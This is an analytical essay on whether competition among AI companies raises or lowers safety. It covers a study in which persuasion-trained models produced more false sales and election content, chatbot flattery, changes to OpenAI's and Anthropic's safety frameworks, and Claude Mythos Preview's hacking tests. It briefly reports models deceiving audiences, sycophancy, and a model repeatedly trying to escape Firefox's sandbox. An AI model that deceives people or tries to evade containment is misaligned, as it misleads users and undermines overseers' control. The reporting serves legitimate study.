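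El and Zou then tested each trained model against its untrained version on a simulated audience. They used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or harmful content. The table gives results for the second training method, which was more successful on average.

| Job | Model | Contests won against untrained version | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
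| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful, but in most cases false content increased. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention that material. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the figure in the article was at least 78. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts also increased. Only disinformation in Llama's posts decreased.

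The percentages in the study's abstract sound more dramatic than these results. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The study did not measure sales; the 6.3% means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests, where an even match would give 50%.

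In one case, a model became more deceptive without becoming more persuasive. With the first training method, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to about 15 in 1,024, while its win rate barely changed. The added deception therefore can't have been a trade-off for greater success, though it may have been a side effect of the training.

Simulated customers may not behave like real ones. El and Zou checked this for Llama's sales pitches by asking people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the result with simulated customers. This confirms that people found the trained model's pitches more persuasive, but not that they preferred the false ones. The researchers did not check their simulated voters or social media users against real people.

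Results also varied with the audience. When El and Zou described its members by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populism still increased, but disinformation in the campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can also look up a claim and punish a false one, which might reduce the problem. But they add that simulated buyers will become more realistic if people let AI assistants shop for them.

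The experiment is about businesses and campaigns that use AI to persuade people, so it doesn't directly measure how users choose between chatbots. It is still relevant because an audience that can't tell which message is false can reward the false one without wanting to be deceived.

### Rinehart's case for correction

Rinehart's argument that competition improves alignment doesn't depend on customers valuing safety. He relies on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in *Searching for Safety* that we often learn which precautions work only after trying them. Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, or trying to predict and prevent harm, from resilience, or becoming better at absorbing shocks. He favoured resilience because each correction adds knowledge that makes the next one easier.

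Rinehart applies this to AI, where developers build systems, look for faults, fix them and learn, using automated auditors such as Petri to measure their progress. He argues that if developers stopped because the next step might be dangerous, they would also lose the chance to learn from it how to manage the danger. He grants that risk may not grow in proportion to capability, and that the improvement seen in 2025 may not continue in much more capable models.

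The April update fits his account well. OpenAI found a weakness that its tests had missed, fixed it in days and promised better tests. Petri also tests for sycophancy, so a developer can measure it without relying on thumbs-up ratings, whose main defect is that they depend on whether users liked an answer. This helps only if the company is willing to act on the score when a less flattering model is also less popular.

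But OpenAI could correct the fault because people noticed it quickly and the company still had the old version. Milder flattery attracts fewer complaints, and Cheng and colleagues found that it is widespread. Learning from mistakes is also a poor strategy when the first mistake could be catastrophic. Rinehart's argument is strongest for faults that developers can find in testing, or that do limited harm before someone finds them.

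### Business buyers and the Pentagon dispute

Businesses might reward safety more than individuals do, because a company that puts a chatbot in front of its customers has to deal with the consequences when the chatbot misleads them. But there is little public evidence about how much this affects what businesses buy. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) attributes businesses' rapid adoption of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to several product launches and doesn't mention safety. Anthropic's reputation for responsibility may also have helped, but a good product would explain the growth without it.

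The Pentagon, a very large customer, punished Anthropic for a safeguard. Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 it lost its Pentagon contract, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, saying it had secured similar limits. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that critics thought the agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of American citizens. Anthropic also lost large partnerships with defence contractors.

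Consumers reacted differently. On Saturday Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that people deleted ChatGPT from their phones that day at almost four times the previous day's rate. Anthropic said more than a million people were signing up for Claude each day, according to *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Michigan Public, 2026).

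This is weak evidence that customers reward safer models, partly because Claude was already climbing. It ranked 124th on 28 January and, by Anthropic's own figure, 42nd on 8 February (EMARKETER, *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*). It entered the top ten on 13 February, after a Super Bowl campaign about OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. The research firm Apptopia agrees that the dispute sped up the rise but attributes most of Claude's success to better products and advertising (*Gen AI Chatbots*, March 2026).

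Many of the people who switched also had political reasons. Some pointed to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a group supporting Donald Trump. Others objected to working with the Pentagon at all. People could switch for these reasons without believing that Claude was safer or knowing much about Anthropic's safety practices. They signed up even though Anthropic had, in the same week, narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model.

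ChatGPT regained first place in March, and early that month its worldwide mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's. But Claude's share of daily users among seven leading chatbot apps kept growing, from roughly 4% in February to 10% in March, according to Apptopia's April edition. The dispute may have brought in many of these people, but the fact that they stayed is stronger evidence that they liked Claude than that they approved of its safeguards.

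### Who suffers the harm

Customers put effective pressure on a company when a fault harms them and they recognise it as a fault. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw the April update because the model's flattery had become so obvious.

Competition for customers puts less pressure on companies to make models safer, or pushes them the other way, when people enjoy what harms them. A user who leaves a conversation wrongly believing they are in the right may rate it highly and come back. OpenAI has sensibly promised to block flattering models even if users rate them highly, but keeping that promise could lose it some users to a rival that hasn't made one.

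Customers have even less reason to act when the harm falls on others. The friend who never gets an apology isn't the chatbot's customer, just as the people who breathe a car's exhaust don't choose the garage that inspects it. The reaction to the Pentagon dispute suggests that some users do care about strangers, but that dispute was public and easy to understand, and people could take a side by downloading a free app. If a company cuts two weeks from testing whether its model helps people make weapons, most customers will notice only that the model came out sooner.

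## How published safety frameworks spread and were later loosened

Companies write safety frameworks partly to deal with dangers that customers can't see, such as a model that could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and GovAI counted 11 other companies that had followed by early 2026. People who believe in a race to the top on safety cite this case most often. But Anthropic and OpenAI, the first two to publish, have since rewritten their frameworks so that some of their commitments depend on what their rivals do.

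### From a threshold to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. It describes a High and a Critical level of capability for each.

A model reaches the High level in biology if it could give a novice (anyone with basic technical training in a relevant field) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools people had in 2021, so the fact that other chatbots already give similar help doesn't exempt a model from the threshold.

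To find out whether a model has reached that level, OpenAI asks it questions about five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the release. Experts wrote the questions, some of which are about fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong. The company tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what an attacker could get out of the model after defeating its safeguards. Reaching a preset score on an automated test suggests that the model may have crossed the threshold.

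The results go to a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for a slower study, such as an experiment in a real laboratory. If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI must protect it against theft and must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. The company might show that the model refuses dangerous requests even when users try to trick it, that monitors catch people who get past the refusals, or that only trusted customers have access. The group then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. OpenAI's management can reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision, which doesn't need approval from anyone outside the company.

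In July 2025 ChatGPT agent became the first product that OpenAI treated as having High capability in biology, although OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had been similarly unsure when it activated its stronger safeguards two months earlier. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so those tests can't show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials could settle the question, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

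### Who published, and when

| Date | Company | Time after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | 3 months |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 8 months |
| February 2025 | Meta | almost 17 months |
| August 2025 | xAI (draft in February 2025) | 23 months |

Anthropic's claim that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a few months describes OpenAI well, but Google DeepMind took eight.

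Governments became involved early. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies, including all five in the table, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta published its framework about a week before the Paris summit, and Microsoft and Amazon published theirs the same month. xAI had only a draft by then. It promised a final version within three months, missed that deadline and published it in August.

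### Imitation or government pressure

These dates suggest that the Seoul deadline influenced the slower companies more than Anthropic's example did. Meta could have copied Anthropic after September 2023, but it published its framework only after promising governments that it would, and just before the deadline. Of the 17 months that Adler cites as a sign of a slow race, about nine came after that promise. If commercial rivalry had been the main cause, we would expect the dates to follow rivals' releases or announcements more closely than they follow international summits.

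The Seoul deadline can't explain OpenAI's framework, which came five months before that summit. But in autumn 2023 the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park. Microsoft described its Deployment Safety Board in response. OpenAI and Anthropic were also both exposed to the idea of such policies, which the nonprofit ARC Evals, now called METR, was promoting. ARC Evals had advised Anthropic on its policy. So OpenAI could have been responding to Anthropic, to the British government or to an idea that many safety researchers already supported.

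The contents of the documents are better evidence of imitation. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI says its Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's updated policy. In another, it says Meta's framework partly informed its five tests for deciding which dangers to track. A danger must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be new, meaning nobody could cause it on that scale without advanced AI, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to undo. Meta published its framework more than a year after OpenAI published its first, so a company that starts late can still improve the work of one that started early. But a company can borrow a good idea without being under competitive pressure, and nothing in these footnotes suggests that OpenAI expected to lose customers or staff if it didn't borrow.

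Amodei says recruitment puts pressure on other companies. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is a plausible example of reputation raising standards, but Amodei does not name the practices or the companies, so others cannot check how often it happens. He also grants that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, and that his approach works best for the leading company, which speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

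Imitation probably explains the design of these frameworks better than it explains how many companies have one. Anthropic and METR supplied a template, and companies then promised in the Seoul commitments to publish frameworks of this kind by a set date. Anthropic still deserves credit, since governments would have found it harder to ask for something no company had tried.

### What the frameworks require

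Most of the frameworks have the same outline of threshold, test and safeguard, but they set very different limits. Meta's 2025 framework counts a capability as critical only if the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already gives the same help, Meta's model might not qualify, though it still could under OpenAI's framework, which uses 2021 as its baseline. Google DeepMind says whether it adopts the measures in its framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

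xAI's August 2025 framework relies more on fixed numbers. One limit is that the model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, such as those about making weapons. Another is that it should lie in less than half of the cases on a public test of honesty. Outsiders can check numbers like these more easily than a company's judgement that a risk is acceptable. But a model that lied in 49% of cases would meet the second limit, so the figure doesn't demand much. A count of companies with frameworks treats this document as equal to Anthropic's or OpenAI's, and so it overstates how far their standards of safety practice have spread.

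### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Its reason, given in the framework, is that such a release could make the world more dangerous and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Before lowering a safeguard, the company says it would:

- confirm rigorously that the rival had released such a system
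- judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge the change publicly
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

These conditions have some value because OpenAI can't use the clause to undercut a careful competitor, and outsiders should find out if it ever lowers a safeguard this way. The weak point is the judgement about overall risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a disaster is 1% and that weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add half a percentage point, raising the risk by half. If a careless rival had already pushed the chance to 10%, the same half point would raise it by only a twentieth, which is much easier to describe as not meaningful. The public would face the same additional danger from OpenAI in both cases. OpenAI also decides for itself whether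 it has met the conditions.

The revision also removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI tracks. Fortune (2025) reports that critics complained that mandatory tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy had become voluntary. OpenAI says in the framework that persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also says that the problem needs solutions across society and that its other rules ban political manipulation. This change doesn't appear to depend on any rival, so competition is at most an indirect explanation.

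Other parts of the framework became stricter. OpenAI began tracking AI self-improvement as a separate danger. It also planned to publish Safeguards Reports with each new model launch, describing protections and how well they work, according to The Decoder.

The framework was strictest at the Critical level, where OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that in August 2026 the company found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in hacking, and paused work on it until stricter security was in place. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also began rewriting the framework, much of which dated back to 2023.

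In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter rule that would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI was reacting more to its own models' abilities and a serious security incident that summer than to a better framework from a competitor.

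### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Until February 2026 Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The commitment always had an exception, and GovAI traces how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, but it would then have to press the American government to regulate.

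Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards, which it could lower only if rivals lacked similar ones. Version 3 starts with weaker promises, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument about its own, Anthropic will delay until it can do the same.

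Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the situation people worry about most in a race. The second promise requires strong evidence about every competitor's precautions, so one competitor whose precautions are unknown may be enough to release Anthropic from it. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, as any company is.

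Anthropic made another promise that fits a race to the top better. If a rival introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match or exceed it. But the company won't necessarily delay a model to do so, and the promise doesn't cover safeguards that would cost Anthropic more than they cost the rival.

Anthropic kept its existing protections, including the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The changes affect what it must do as models become more dangerous. For example, it now recommends that the whole industry protect models against theft by hostile states, but it no longer promises to do this alone.

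### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic mainly argues that a careful company could make the world less safe by pausing alone, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Semafor reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is direct evidence that competitive pressure led a company to weaken a promise. But Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for a race to the bottom that it expected, as OpenAI had done the year before.

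Anthropic also told investors about the conflict. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* quotes a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't take them. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, which makes the statement more credible than most publicity, but lawyers also encourage companies to list every risk they can think of.

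Competition wasn't the only reason. GovAI notes that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating the work of entry-level researchers, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to publish a detailed case that it had controlled the risks of a model pursuing its own goals, though it published a report on sabotage risk for Opus 4.6 anyway. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.

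Anthropic had previously adjusted its rules to fit what it could manage. In the first year of the rules, it finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the same month it activated its stronger safeguards, it narrowed the range of insiders its security had to stop. These changes may be sensible corrections to rules the company wrote before it had any experience applying them, and Anthropic disclosed the late tests itself. Still, a company faces less pressure when it can rewrite a commitment that becomes difficult instead of having to meet it.

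### Version 3 in use

The higher threshold concerns AI that could double the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it was close to this threshold, and on 10 November that it had met it, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. Anthropic said the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company wasn't certain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is going.

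It is cautious to declare a threshold reached before any single model has clearly crossed it, and doing so suggests that GovAI was right about the old incentives. It is also easier to be candid when the consequences are lighter. At this threshold, version 3.0 calls for ambitious security research, records of all the company's critical AI development, careful tests of how its models behave, and a Risk Report that at least one outside expert reviews. It doesn't commit the company to stopping if it can't keep state-backed thieves out.

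Anthropic has met some of its new goals. It planned to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers. The method had to work at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran between April and September. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than 60 pages on whether its models might secretly work against people, and includes a review by Claude of the company's own assessment.

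Anthropic has also tightened its oversight since February. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The Trust helps choose Anthropic's board and has no financial stake in the company.

### Broken promise or honest correction?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises are worth much. The old exception is only a partial defence because, as GovAI observes, Anthropic had given the impression that its promise to pause was binding and didn't correct people who thought so.

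GovAI was rather negative about version 3 at first but became more positive. It had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and it thought openly dropping the promise was better than keeping it and using the exception. But even a doubtful promise can have an effect, because if Anthropic had released a dangerous model in spite of it, journalists and regulators could have pointed to a clear breach. A release is unlikely to attract the same attention if Anthropic acknowledges in a Risk Report that the risk is high and justifies going ahead. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, since a company wouldn't give up that much revenue for show.

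Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, blames companies for the competitive pressure they face. He told Axios that they have stalled meaningful regulation for years. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said. He thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to make their voluntary commitments law.

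The history of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, supports much of this charge. The bill would have required developers to follow written safety plans and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had already published frameworks or promised to do so, opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

The charge is less fair to Anthropic, but it has some basis. Anthropic asked for changes that would have weakened the state's power to act before any harm occurred, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The following year it endorsed California's next attempt. GovAI nevertheless thinks Anthropic has lobbied less for strong rules than its own argument requires, since a law that binds every company is the obvious solution if none can safely act alone.

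### Late and missing system cards

A framework helps outsiders judge a model only if the company publishes its findings. By 2024 the leading American developers usually released a system card or similar report with each important model, but several launches in 2025 did not follow this practice.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The first version was short and didn't mention Google's safety framework. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The next day OpenAI published version 2 of its framework, in which it promised to report its tests and reasoning for major deployments, though OpenAI largely decides which deployments count as major.

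xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 with no published report on its safety tests, although it claimed that the model was the best in the world. Researchers at rival companies objected in public. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's approach to safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless". Marks acknowledged that his own company, OpenAI and Google had problems with their releases too, but said they at least did something to assess safety before launch and documented it.

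xAI published a model card six weeks after the launch, on the same day as its final framework. The criticism may have helped, and this is how reputation among peers should work. But xAI had been promising the framework since February, and people had been using Grok 4 throughout those six weeks. Rivals have an interest in criticising one another, which can be useful because they know where to look. Noam Brown of OpenAI, for instance, has faulted Anthropic for how it ruled out dangerous research abilities in its own models.

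### Independent grades

The nonprofit SaferAI scores how well AI companies manage risk, relying heavily on their published policies. In 2025 Anthropic received 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Google DeepMind published its safety framework nine months before Meta but scored slightly lower, so publishing early doesn't guarantee a better framework.

In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies on a wider range of evidence, including how they behave. In December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai also received a D, up from an F in July. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had improved slightly over the same five months, while Anthropic, xAI and Meta had not. No company received better than a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people.

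These grades are compatible with a weak race to the top, in which some trailing companies move closer to the leader. But five months is a short period, and companies can raise a grade by disclosing more without becoming safer. Tegmark runs the institute that publishes the index, so a company he criticises might question its independence, although outside experts assign the grades. The December edition came before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so its grades don't take that decision into account.

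### From promise to law

California was the first American state to make these voluntary practices a legal minimum. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. A launch like Grok 4's would now risk a fine as well as public criticism from competitors. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's approach.

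The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act's duties are binding, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply, and signing it is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

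OpenAI chose to stop tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but it has since written a second document to meet the Californian and European rules, and that document covers harmful manipulation. The European code requires signatories to assess manipulation as a risk. Persuasion and harmful manipulation aren't identical categories, but they overlap enough that OpenAI must again examine this kind of danger, whatever its rivals do.

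OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes only part of what the company does. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond the law, uses different definitions of catastrophic risk and doesn't depend on how much computing power a model required. Anthropic also keeps a separate legal document. Keeping the documents separate lets a company try stricter practices without making each one a legal duty, but it also leaves the company free to drop them.

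The laws make it harder to tell what voluntary competition still achieves. GovAI finds that the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports looks broadly consistent with what California and the European code already expect companies to give regulators. Anthropic publishes the reports, which helps outsiders. But if other companies now produce similar reports, the law will be at least as likely a reason as Anthropic's example.

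The minimum standard is also fairly low. California holds each company to the framework the company wrote, without specifying which dangers are unacceptable or when companies must stop. A company can weaken its framework without the state's permission, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The European code goes further, because a company that signs it agrees not to proceed with a model unless it has judged the serious risks acceptable. The company still proposes the criteria for that judgement, though regulators can challenge them.

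## Claude Mythos Preview and the response of software security

Holding back a dangerous model protects people only until somebody else builds a similar one. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had trained a model too good at hacking to release to the public, and that it would first let selected organisations use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. By the autumn some of the largest software makers were fixing many times more security flaws than a year earlier. The pressure on them came more from attackers who might soon have the same ability than from a rival's product.

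### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose hacking ability, according to Anthropic, comes from its skill at programming and reasoning. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Developers have since fixed both.

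Anthropic said it couldn't release the model widely until it had safeguards that reliably blocked the most dangerous uses. It also expected other developers to reach the same level soon, perhaps including some who cared less about safety. In the meantime, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave early access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source security. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

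### What the British tests found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a small target using one skill. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

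The second kind is a 32-step simulated attack on a whole company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. A newer version completed that one in three of ten attempts and the company network in six, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

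These networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected company systems once it had access to the network, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against good defences.

Anthropic was right that other developers would soon have models with similar abilities. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. AISI dates both jumps to April 2026, the month of Anthropic's announcement.

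### Firefox and Windows

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview had found 271 of them, all of which Mozilla fixed in a single release. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning ordinary browsing could trigger them. An attacker would usually still need to combine several such bugs to get through Firefox's layers of protection.

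The new model was only partly responsible for the rise in Mozilla's fixes. They had already reached between 60 and 70 a month in February and March, when Mozilla was using Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model. Its engineers had built a system that directs a model to find a bug in one part of the code and write a test that proves the bug is real. The test is important because earlier AI tools had produced many plausible but false reports, which took engineers time to reject. The system also removes duplicates and sends the remaining reports to the right people. When Mythos Preview became available, Mozilla could swap it into the existing system.

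Fixing the bugs still took a lot of human work, and more than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla's logs also showed that the model tried many times to escape from one of the browser's protected areas and failed because engineers had redesigned it in recent years.

Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all" (The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*). Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it had seen, which is some reason to think that AI isn't uncovering an endless supply of new kinds of bugs. But programmers keep adding code, and a better model may find bugs that Mythos missed. In November, Firefox 160 fixed almost 100 more flaws.

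Microsoft's response was larger and came later. ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site relaying figures from BleepingComputer, gives these monthly totals:

| Month | Flaws fixed in 2025 | Flaws fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April | 126 | 165 |
| May | 78 | 137 |
| June | 66 | 206 |
| July | 130 | 622 |
| August | 111 | 421 |
| September | 86 | 974 |
| October | 172 | 1,411 |
| November | 63 | 1,235 |

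From July to November 2026, Microsoft fixed about eight times as many flaws as in the same months of 2025. In the first three months of 2026, before Anthropic's announcement, it had fixed slightly fewer than a year earlier. Totals vary with what people count. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives 1,093 for November, which differs from another count by 142, the number of flaws in Microsoft's Edge browser.

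Microsoft's statements don't support crediting Mythos Preview for the figures in the table. The company told CRN that its April release did not reflect a significant rise in discoveries by AI (CRN's *Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*). A month later, Microsoft said in *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) that no single model was driving the increase. It had built a scanner, MDASH, that combines several AI models. The scanner helped find 16 of the flaws fixed in May, according to Techzine's *Microsoft patches 137 vulnerabilities and deploys AI scanner*. Shortly before the July release, Microsoft warned customers to expect a flood of fixes as it used the scanner more widely, CyberScoop (2026) reports.

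Microsoft was also a Glasswing partner, so Mythos Preview may have found some of these flaws or led the company to scan faster. But Microsoft hasn't said how many the model found. The surge is good evidence that AI raised the standard of performance in finding and fixing flaws, but weaker evidence that Mythos Preview did.

Most other partners have said more about finding flaws than about fixing them. Anthropic reported in its first *Project Glasswing* update (2026), published on 22 May, that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic did not give the total number of flaws the partners had fixed.

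The same update has a better figure for Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. Business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code in three weeks. Companies didn't need the restricted model to start patching, though Anthropic says Glasswing prompted many of them to.

### The queue for volunteers

Businesses can tell their own engineers to fix a flaw, but much of the world's software also depends on open-source code, which anyone can inspect and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic has used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Openwall (2026), which hosts an open-source security mailing list, reproduces the early totals for reports and fixes from Anthropic's public dashboard, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest totals.

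| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed doubled, from about 6% to 12%. But the number of reported flaws not known to be fixed also grew, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500, because Anthropic sent reports much faster than maintainers could deal with them.

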